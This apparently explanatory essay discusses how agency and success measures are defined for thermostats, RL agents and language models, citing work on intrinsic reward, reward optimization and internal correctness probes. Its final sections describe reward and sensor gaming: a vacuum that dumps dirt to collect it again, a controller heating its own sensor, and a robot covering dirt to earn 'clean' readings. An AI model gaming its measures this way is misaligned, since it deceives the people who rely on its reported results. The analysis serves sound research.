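The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton take this view in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They picture each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions, rather than looking for a canonical definition. An agent's position is its profile, and clusters of points might correspond to different types of agent.

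### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton concentrate on seven dimensions:

- Representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours available to it.
- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or a value function, and using internal resources to pursue them.
- Expectation: using representations and goals together to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
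- Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour by its expected value or by some other criterion.
- Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- Learning: detecting when a situation or an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising its expectations.
- Autonomy: exercising the other six capacities without outside control or intervention.

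A value function is a success measure because it gives each state a number for how good it is. Expectation requires a similar measure, because a system must rank outcomes to assign them expected values. Learning, as defined here, doesn't require one, because a system that predicted 19°C and measured 17°C has made a prediction error whether or not it ranks one temperature above the other.

A sponge larva has a low degree of agency. It has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path, but the larva uses outside information and its own resources to accomplish a task. Chai and Railton compare the larva to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering at random, checks the dust periodically and turns itself on or off accordingly.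 They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people keep its limitations in mind.

They add that if very simple systems can have a little agency, it is easier to see how evolution could have produced agents from parts that were not agents. This is a reason to expect borderline cases, but it doesn't prove that agency itself is gradual, because a gradual process can still lead to a sharp change, as when water warms gradually and then boils at a definite temperature.

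Chai and Railton also disagree with those who require an agent's goals to be its own. The goals of current AI systems mostly come from outside. A passenger gives a self-driving car its destination, for example, and the car works out only the subgoals and plans. But Chai and Railton don't think agency inherently involves outside goals, since humans and other natural agents revise their end goals as well as their plans. Fixed responses use few resources and work well in familiar circumstances, but they make a system less flexible. On this account, a system that gets all its end goals from others can still be an agent, though a more limited one. However, none of the seven capacities directly measures where a goal came from. Autonomy comes closest, but it concerns outside control while the system is running.

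### Scoring a thermostat

Chai and Railton's minimal cases are a single nerve cell and a light switch that detects motion. Each can only start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, and Chai and Railton note that people don't think of such things as having much agency. They don't score a thermostat, but their definitions are clear enough that someone else could. The table compares a thermostat with the earlier controller that learns from reward and considers only the next step.

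| Capacity | Thermostat | Controller that learns from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Low: one temperature reading | Low: one reading and a list of two actions |
| Goal-directedness | Low: a set point | Low: a reward for each temperature |
| Expectation | None | Some: an estimated reward for each action |
| Decision-making | Low: a comparison selects "on" or "off" | Some: it selects the action with the higher estimate |
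| Planning and self-monitoring | None | None |
| Learning | None | Some: it corrects its estimates |
| Autonomy | High, but with little to exercise | High, with slightly more to exercise |

The thermostat scores above zero on four of the seven, but two of those scores are generous. It scores above zero on decision-making only because the definition allows criteria other than expected value. It scores high on autonomy because it can run for years without intervention, but autonomy is the capacity to exercise the other six, and the thermostat has very little of those.

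This result is more useful than just saying whether the thermostat is an agent. For instance, its score of zero for learning implies that it won't adjust if somebody rewires it to a cooler.

### Other choices of dimensions

Researchers who treat agency as having several dimensions disagree about which ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four and grade each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Goal complexity ranges from directly pursuing a single goal to generating goals of its own. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people. They graded four systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools.

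| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On the same scale, a thermostat would get 3 for efficacy and AlphaGo would get 1, because the thermostat has a constrained effect on a physical environment while AlphaGo affects only a game. These scores seem absurd as a measure of agency but make more sense as a rough guide to risk, since a faulty thermostat can let the pipes freeze. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the scale as a guide to risk.

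Profiles often give no answer to the question of which of two systems is more of an agent. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a condition under which they do. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of systems $A$ and $B$ on dimension $i$, then $A$ has more agency than $B$ when

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

By this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car has more than AlphaGo. The other three of the six possible pairs have no ranking. Adding dimensions makes rankings rarer. If scores on seven dimensions were independent and never tied, one of two systems would score higher on all seven in only 1 of 64 comparisons on average.

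A ladder of levels avoids this problem because each level includes everything below it. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a symposium report, describes the philosopher Jeff Sebo's ladder. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to revise beliefs and desires in light of reasons. At the same symposium, Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher, applied three criteria close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues to reinforcement learning. She found rudimentary forms of all three, so even conditions that look all-or-nothing can come in degrees.

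### Where a success measure comes in

Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Following Dennett, Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbances. A thermostat barely qualifies, and a pocket calculator doesn't because it maintains no such state.

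For high-level goal-directedness, a system must also represent how valuable outcomes are, separately represent which actions lead to which outcomes, and combine the two to choose an action. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, in which a system stores the values of the actions themselves.

Goal-directed action can be told apart from habit when an outcome loses its value. In a typical experiment, researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less as soon as it returns to the lever, it was acting on the value of the food and not from habit.

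The learning controller fails the equivalent test. Its estimates at 18°C were −0.5 for heating and −4.5 for not heating. If the household now lowers the target from 20°C to 16°C, the controller still heats, because heating has the higher estimate. The room reaches 19°C, the reward is −9, and the estimate for heating falls to −4.75. The controller leaves the heater off only after this update. A controller that stored the value of each temperature, and separately what the heater does, would have left it off the first time.

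In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI define "agenticness" by how complex a system's goals and surroundings can be, how well it adapts and how little supervision it needs. They don't specify its inner workings, and assume only that people can model the system as having goals, which may be external, such as a set of instructions. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) grade systems on how they generate actions, model the outcomes and adapt. They accept that agency is a spectrum but exclude the thermostat from it, because it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

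| Account | Dimensions | Does it include an internal success measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Railton | The seven capacities | Yes, as part of expectation |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Only for high-level goal-directedness |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | No |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | No |
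| Miehling and colleagues | Action generation, outcome model, adaptation | No, only an objective |

None of the five requires an internal measure of success for a system to have any agency. Those that include such a measure treat it as a sign of a more developed agent. This substantially weakens the definition, but it keeps the idea that a system able to evaluate outcomes can do things a thermostat cannot.

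### What engineers mean by "agent"

Most engineers who build LLM agents don't need a theory of purpose to name what they are building. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had earlier collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. In the loop, the language model requests an action, such as running a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose its next request.

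Willison uses "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. This is a much weaker requirement than a measure of success, since a loop that always stops after 50 steps meets it whether or not it has succeeded. Conversely, a thermostat has a set point, but its loop never finishes. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because one language model can set a goal for another. He also denies that AI agents have agency in the human sense of forming their own goals and taking responsibility for their actions.

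The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* reserves "agentic AI" mainly for systems in which several AI agents work together. Benthall and Clark give this arrangement less weight, comparing it to dividing a program into subroutines. They think "agentic AI" in practice means a way of delivering software, in which a supplier puts an application to work on multi-step tasks inside a company's operations. A robot that explored the deep sea by itself and collected unknown forms of life would adapt to a complex environment, but it would not be agentic AI in this sense.

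In Benthall and Clark's account, the people who use and pay for the application decide what counts as success, and the application's designer turns their needs into tests. Once those tests are good enough, a simpler program can often replace the language model. This change would lower the application's score on most of the profiles above without making it worse at its job.

### Acting for somebody else

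In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. For example, company directors act for shareholders, and attorneys act for clients. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list principles that come with the relationship, including rules about disclosing information, staying within one's authority, being loyal and delegating work.

A fisherman who works for himself pursues goals but is nobody's agent in law. An attorney is a legal agent because the goal she pursues at work is her client's. Having a goal that comes from outside is therefore normal for a legal agent, though it disqualifies a machine on the ownership view. OpenAI drew on both meanings of "agent" in its October 2025 publicity, which Willison criticised as vague, when it described an agent as a system that works independently "on behalf of the user". Working independently depends on a system's capacities,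 but working on somebody's behalf is a relationship that a system can have whatever its capacities. Even a thermostat, which owes nobody any loyalty, works on a householder's behalf.

### Is a profile enough?

One objection is that a profile describes a system but does not determine whether it is an agent. Anything could have a score on any list of dimensions, and whoever chooses the dimensions must already have an idea of agency to include planning and leave out weight.

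Most of these accounts do exclude some things from being agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a thing with no goal, or no influence on its environment, is not an agent. Dung considers a robot that moves entirely at random. It moves and affects the world without help, but it is not an agent because it has no goal. These exclusions answer the objection, but the minimum is a single condition, the pursuit of a goal. The dispute over what it takes to have a goal therefore returns for systems near the minimum, such as thermostats.

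Defenders of profiles can reply that prediction and regulation don't require deciding whether a system is an agent. In Facal's report, Sebo advises people to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and to ask which capacities matter for the question at hand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system with very restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Regulators already use levels of automation for self-driving cars in a similar way.

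Rules need cut-offs. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public database of agentic systems in use, needed criteria for inclusion. But a cut-off can suit its purpose without marking where agency begins, just as a speed limit doesn't mark where danger begins, and different rules can use different cut-offs. A bigger practical difficulty is that profiles change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that giving the same model new tools or memory can alter its profile, so regulators may have to reassess it for each use.

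The reply goes too far, because prediction and regulation need more than a profile. Two thermostats with set points of 20°C and 5°C have the same capacities and therefore the same profile, but one keeps a house comfortable and the other lets it get close to freezing. To predict the temperature in either house, one also has to know the set point.

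## Where the success measure sits

The set points of those two thermostats are easy to find because each is a number on a dial. In a system that has learned what to do, the measure of success is harder to locate. Some part of the system may compute it while the system acts, as the definition requires. Or it may have existed only during training, or only in the designer's mind, leaving only behaviour that suits it. Even when a reward arrives at every step, researchers disagree about whether it comes from inside the agent, because they draw the agent's boundary in different places.

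### Reward and the boundary of the agent

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, puts reward in the environment. The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. Reward has to be outside because it defines the task. If a heating controller could set its own reward, it could give itself the maximum in a freezing house and would have nothing to learn.

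This rule puts the boundary inside the body, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. Sutton and Barto accept that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their bodies. The boundary marks the limit of what the agent fully controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

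By this rule, a thermostat's set point is part of its environment, because the thermostat cannot change it. In one of the textbook's examples, the learning agent runs a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces useful chemicals. The agent's action is to choose a target temperature, which becomes the set point for a simpler control system that turns the heating on and off to reach it. That simpler system is in effect a thermostat, and all of it is in the learning agent's environment.

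The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects that the world only changes state, and that the agent turns the change into a reward. This is hard to deny outside games and simulations. When a room warms from 18°C to 19°C, a reward of −1 exists only if something computes it.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the same position and weighs its advantages and drawbacks. When the environment supplies the reward, researchers can compare agents fairly by a single standard. If each agent computes its own reward, researchers lose that standard, but the environment no longer needs a built-in reward. This matters outside simulations, because nobody can add a reward function to the real world.

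*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) accommodates both sides by dividing the environment into an external part and an internal part. The internal part is made up of systems inside the animal but outside the part that learns. It includes a critic, which computes the reward and sends it to the part that learns. In an animal, the dopamine system would perform some of these functions. The animal as a whole therefore turns changes in the world into reward, as Goldberg holds, while the part that learns cannot alter the result, as the textbook requires. The dispute is then mostly about whether "agent" means the whole animal or only the part that learns.

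This picture also undermines defining intrinsic reward as reward generated inside the agent. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that an agent generates all of its reward signals internally, so their location cannot distinguish curiosity from a desire for food. Both also depend on what happens outside the agent. A meal is more rewarding to a hungry animal, and a curious animal needs events it can learn to predict.

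Moving the boundary can change what is true of "the agent" even though the device behaves the same. Suppose a heating controller rounds its reading to the nearest degree, and the reward is again the negative squared distance from 20°C. If the rounding is part of the agent, the agent's states are exact temperatures, and the immediate rewards at 18.4°C and 17.6°C are −2.56 and −5.76. If the rounding is part of the environment, both temperatures reach the agent as "18", a state whose average reward is −4.16 if the two are equally common. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that even optimal value functions depend on such choices, and that the same theoretical analysis can give different guarantees for equivalent versions of a problem.

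Anyone who says that an agent needs an internal success measure therefore has to add what it is internal to.

### Separating reward from fitness

Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but no animal receives a signal that counts its descendants. It receives signals about food, pain and warmth. Singh and colleagues turned this difference into a formal framework with two success measures. A fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole life from outside. A reward function $r$ supplies the numbers from which the agent learns. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

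$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random from those the agent might be born into, and $h$ is the history of an agent that spends its life in $E$ learning from $r$. The formula describes two nested searches. In the inner search, the agent looks for behaviour that increases $r$ during its life. In the outer search, evolution, or a researcher in its place, selects the $r$ whose learners end up with the highest $F$.

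The researchers ran the outer search by brute force, simulating many lives with each of thousands of reward functions and averaging the fitness for each function. As a baseline, they used rewards based directly on fitness, with one value for events that raise fitness and a lower value for everything else.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between lives. Each meal ended the agent's hunger for one step and added one to its fitness. Water added nothing, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers defined it. The best of the 3,240 combinations was this:

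| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was almost always hungry, so the first row mattered most. It amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough.

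The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the single step when the box was half open. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. This time the researchers tried 54,000 rewards. One version had no food during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

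The best reward in that version was −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 when it was hungry otherwise. Opening a box therefore reduced the penalty slightly, even when the box was empty. The agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and when food appeared, it immediately ate at nearly its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. It usually came to wait beside one box until the box closed, while the first agent ran back and forth and ate from both.

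For 10,000 steps, the first agent received more reward for some results than for others, although its fitness stayed at zero. Someone who judged its success by fitness alone would have seen no difference between playing with the boxes and standing still.

The largest effect appeared in a later version of the work, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could not see a worm until it reached it, and it planned as if its current observation contained everything that mattered. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that moved at random ate about 61 worms on average. An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one. It got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found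 food before.

The best reward gave 0.147 for having just eaten and up to 0.989 for novelty. The novelty part was

$$0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action it had not taken there for ten steps earned 0.89, about six times as much as a meal. This agent kept exploring the corridors and ate about 409 worms.

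These results need some caution, since the researchers chose what the reward could depend on and included novelty expecting it to help. In the first two experiments, part of the benefit also came from a quirk of the learning method. The agent's initial estimates were close to zero, so a reward that was usually slightly negative made untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encouraged exploration. The best fitness-based rewards had this advantage too, but still did worse.

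Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. A reward counts as more extrinsic the more directly the rewarded thing contributes to fitness. Eating contributes more directly than play does, but it still only predicts reproductive success. The animal studies they cite fit this view. In some, monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no other reward, and hungry rats sometimes preferred exploring to eating. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food.

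### Why a limited agent may need a different goal

Designers can use the same separation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* whether an artificial agent should have the same goal as its designer. They found that the designer often does better by giving it a different one, because the agent has limits such as a short planning horizon or a poor model of its surroundings.

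Their first experiment used the worm and the three corridors again, but the agent could see the worm, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it planned. The worm was never more than eight steps away. An agent that planned three steps ahead and received reward only for eating rated all its options equally when the worm was five steps away. Adding a reward for novelty made it explore systematically until the worm came within range. In some cases this helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. The novelty reward didn't help an agent that could plan eight steps ahead, because that agent could already do as well as possible, or one that didn't plan at all, because it could not use any reward.

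Other limits had similar effects. One agent had to get past a dark room of two squares that its location sensor could not tell apart. With reward only for eating, it kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. Another agent kept trying to push through the wind from a giant fan, although walking around was quicker. In both cases the best reward included a penalty for being in places that the agent's model predicted badly. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step. Its first column is for the hidden worms from the earlier experiment, this time over 200,000 steps.

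| Agent | Hidden worms | Dark room | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Reward only for eating | 0.00001 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Without the limitation, or close to it | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The reward found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, and the reward found with the fan worked well in the dark room, so neither was specific to one room. Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having a goal of its own. The planning experiment is consistent with this.

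This seems to contradict Sutton and Barto, who advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If the program is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may take them even when that loses the game. The thirsty agent supports both views, since a small penalty for thirst led to more meals, but a large one made the agent drink so much that it didn't eat.

Engineers have met the same trade-off in much larger systems. Mathewson recounts how OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota using a reward that combined many signals from the game. When its researchers rewarded only wins and losses, the system learned about ten times more slowly. Sony AI at first rewarded a racing program for its progress around the track, but the program would follow a fast opponent rather than risk passing, so the team had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

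An agent can do best by a standard it never receives while learning from a different one, and this is the important result for the definition. The thirsty agent has an internal measure, but if "success" means fitness, it isn't a measure of success, and one that tracked fitness more closely would have left the agent less fit.

### Reward in training and reward in use

All of these agents received rewards throughout their lives. Many modern systems receive them only in training. Engineers often train such systems by a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual and less likely if they led to less:

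$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes an observation $o$ and gives a probability for each action $a$. The rule that changes the weights uses the reward $R$, the usual reward $b$, and $\alpha$, which sets the size of the change. The reward is not an input to the policy.

Suppose the heating controller has one weight for "on" at 18°C and one for "off", both at zero, so it picks each action half the time. As before, heating brings a reward of −1 and not heating brings −9, so the usual reward is −5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a trial of heating raises the weight for "on" by $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and lowers the weight for "off" by the same amount. The probability of heating rises from 50% to about 60%. A trial of not heating leaves the weights at the same values, because its reward is 4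 below the usual reward.

After many trials the controller almost always heats at 18°C. Its weights rank the two actions but do not estimate reward, and adding 1,000 to the weights for both actions would not change its behaviour. The weights also do not rank a room at 19°C above one at 17°C. The earlier controller, which learned by Q-learning, stores reward estimates of −0.5 and −4.5, so it keeps a trace of the measure even after engineers freeze it. Two controllers can therefore learn the same behaviour from the same reward but differ in whether they still contain anything like that reward.

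Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued more broadly that reward only shapes whatever computations a system happens to perform in training. This challenged the assumption, held by many people who worried about advanced AI, that a system trained on reward would come to want reward. If the system's computations lead it to seek pizza, and pizza brings reward, then training strengthens the tendency to seek pizza. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the pizza example, it would have to choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Sam Ringer made the related point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that the policy never receives the reward and only undergoes the changes that the reward causes.

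As a description of policy-gradient training, this is right. But critics raised several objections to the broader conclusion.

"The agent" can mean either the learning algorithm or the policy it produces. The algorithm does adjust the weights to increase reward, whatever the policy aims at. This is the same dispute about where an agent's boundary lies, but here the boundary is between training and what comes after it. Kenton and his co-authors made a similar distinction when they attributed agency to the training process and not to the frozen policy.

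The policy may also be less isolated from reward than it appears from the equation. Many systems train a critic to predict future reward, and the critic often shares network layers with the policy. The shared layers learn features that help predict reward, and the policy can use them.

The clearest exceptions are systems that plan. MuZero, a program from DeepMind that learned to play games without being given their rules, uses a learned model to imagine sequences of moves. In video games, it scores a sequence of $n$ moves by

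$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^{n} v$$

where each $r$ is a reward it predicts along the way and $v$ is its estimate of what will follow. It uses these scores to decide which move to make. Here something very close to a reward function is inside the system and in use while it plays. One could reply that MuZero aims at whatever its network predicts to be rewarding, which may differ from the real reward. That is true, but it also applies to the thermostat with the sun on its sensor, and it doesn't make the measure any less internal. A Decision Transformer, another kind of system, even receives the total reward it should aim for as an input.

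In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Within that limit, the argument shows that training on reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, but not that it never will. A policy that learned during training what its trainers were scoring might come to aim for the score because that was the simplest way to do well on many tasks. It might also pursue a high score as a means to some other goal.

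*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes target states, which a system acts to bring about, from success metrics, by which feedback changes the system. Both are at work at once in people, but only target states are still at work in an agent whose training has ended. According to the essay, humans are born with very few target states and acquire the rest from feedback during their lives.

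The definition's third claim is that an agent contains a success metric, something that ranks results. A frozen policy can pursue a target state without one. Whether a particular policy has one depends on how it represents its target, and knowing the training method is not enough to settle that.

### Signals of success inside language models

Large language models are the obvious systems to examine. Developers train many of them to reason by rewarding correct answers, but the models receive no reward when people later use them. Researchers can also inspect the models' internal states, unlike those of animals, for anything that tracks success.

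The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Anqi Zhang and colleagues applied probes to models that work through a problem at length and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. At each intermediate answer, the probe used the hidden state to predict whether the answer was correct. Its predictions were highly accurate. They were also well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. The probe could often predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer.

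The researchers then used the probe to stop the models once an answer looked correct. This cut the text the models generated by 24% without making their answers worse. Without the probe, the models kept reasoning after they had reached a correct answer, so the researchers concluded that the models encode correctness but don't make full use of it.

A signal can be readable without guiding action. A thermostat's plastic casing warms and cools with the room, so a sensitive enough instrument could read the room's temperature from it, but the switch would behave the same way if the casing stayed cold. Similarly, a probe shows that information is present, but the researcher may be the only one using it. The probe may also have picked up something that correlates with correctness, such as how easy the problem is.

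Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it guides action. Andrew Lee and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025). They trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 9 can reach 24 with 3 × 5 + 9. The model tried one combination after another and checked each against the target. The researchers found internal weights associated with words such as "success" and "incorrect". They also found that the checking depended mainly on certain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text. Disabling as few as three heads stopped the model from verifying its answers.

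This is much stronger evidence for an internal success measure. The model compares a result with a standard and depends on that comparison to recognise a solution, as the definition requires. But the measure is narrow, since it works on a number that the puzzle supplies, and the researchers chose to study a model whose reasoning always followed the same format. They found similar components in a general reasoning model from DeepSeek, which suggests that the mechanism is not unique to their model.

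*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, more generally, that language models contain a small set of "value neurons" that represent how well the model expects to do from its current position. It also reports neurons that respond when the outcome differs from this expectation, which it compares to dopamine neurons. Interventions on the value neurons showed that they matter for the model's reasoning, but not why. They may hold the measure of success, or they may support something else that the reasoning depends on.

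### An experiment that could decide it

To test whether a component ranks results, an experimenter could change the suspected measure without breaking anything, predict what the system should do instead, and check whether it does. This would be a better test than damaging the component, which cannot on its own show that the component ranks results.

The two heating controllers from earlier behave identically, but one computes $u = 20 - T$ and the other looks up the same power settings in a table. If an engineer changes the stored 20 to 18, the first controller adjusts every power setting and keeps the house cooler in any weather. Changing one entry in the table only changes the power setting at one temperature. So only the first controller contains a standard that guides its behaviour as a whole, although watching the heater would not reveal this. The engineer has to change the stored value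 rather than the sensor readings, because a sensor that read two degrees too high would make both houses cooler.

For a language model, researchers could start with the signal that a probe uses to tell whether an answer is correct. Just after the model reaches a wrong answer, they would set the signal to the value it normally has after a right one. If the signal guides the model, the model should then stop and submit the wrong answer. If they instead give the signal its wrong-answer value after a right answer, the model should reject that answer and keep looking. The model's other abilities should stay intact, and random changes of the same size should not have the same effect.

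The researchers should also repeat the test on unrelated tasks. A signal that controlled stopping in arithmetic puzzles, programming and travel bookings would be a general success measure, while one that worked only for arithmetic would be more like the checking heads in the Countdown model. If the signal also favoured a different result as soon as the user changed the goal, without retraining, it would be measuring success at the current task and not just detecting the kind of answer that earned reward in training.

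A negative result would be less informative, because the researchers might have changed the wrong signal, or the model might spread its measure over many components. Even a positive result would not show that the goal came from the model. In Countdown, the puzzle supplies the target number, just as the householder supplies the heating controller's setting of 20.

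## What an agent can know about the outcomes of its actions

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described in 1934 how a tick finds a meal. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a bare patch of skin, bores in and drinks. If it lands on something cold, it has missed, and it climbs back up to wait again. The tick can therefore tell a hit from a miss, though it cannot detect mammals or blood as such. Von Uexküll reported that ticks will bore through an artificial membrane and drink whatever liquid is behind it if the liquid is at the right temperature.

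A thermostat can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the set point is 20°C and the sensor reads 2° high. A controller with an integrator drives the measured error to zero, so the reading stays at 20°C while the room stays at 18°C. The controller has fully succeeded by the only measure it can compute, and a better controller with the same sensor would only hold the room at 18°C more steadily.

The language model that solved Countdown puzzles had an easier task because the target and its own result were both in the text it was processing. A meal of blood and a warm room are outside the systems that pursue them, and only some of their effects reach the sensors. An agent can check a result again, but this only gives it another observation, so it always evaluates evidence of an outcome rather than the outcome itself.

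The tick may not know the outcome of its action even afterwards, which is a different problem from being unable to foresee it. *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the second problem with a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls off an airliner overhead. Crossing was still rational, because rationality depends on what he could expect and not on what happened.

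Some animals do not use the evidence available to them. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung. According to *Intelligent Agents*, if somebody takes the ball away on the way to the nest, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest without it.

### Three separate faults

A success measure can differ from what the owner wants because somebody chose it badly. For example, a vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it collects may dump its dirt on the floor to pick it up again. Perfect sensors would not fix this, because the vacuum cleaner really does collect all the dirt it gets credit for, so its designer has to change the measure.

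An agent can also have the right measure of success but poor sensors. If the householder wants the room at 20°C and the thermostat is set to 20°C but misreads the temperature, only the sensor needs repair.

Finally, the agent may be able to influence its own sensors. Suppose a heating controller can point a warm-air vent at its temperature sensor. If it does, the reading can reach 20°C while the house is still cold. The controller's aim is right and the sensor accurately measures the air around it, but the reading is no longer good evidence about the room.

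Influence over the sensors is usually the most serious of these faults, because it gets worse as the agent searches harder for good readings. The thermostat with the biased sensor still warms the room from 13°C to 18°C when it raises its reading from 15 to 20. But a search for the action with the best readings also favors actions that make the readings better than the actual outcome, and the more actions an agent can consider, the more likely it is to find one.

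### A robot and a dirty floor

Researchers describe situations like these with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, along with three functions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$. $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of then observing $o$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward, which depends on the true state. The agent never receives the state. Instead it keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability to every state, and updates it after each action and observation:

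$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the agent makes the observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has to clean a floor that is certainly dirty. It can scrub the floor or cover the dirt with a mat.

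| Action | Chance that the floor is clean afterwards | Chance of a "clean" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 80% | 95% if the floor is clean, 10% if it is dirty |
| Cover | 0% | 99% |

Scrubbing produces a "clean" reading with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

If the robot earns one point for each "clean" reading, it can expect 0.78 points from scrubbing and 0.99 from covering, so it covers the dirt. It doesn't need to know that the mat hides the dirt. A robot that learned by trial and error would reach the same policy just by averaging the points it got from each action.

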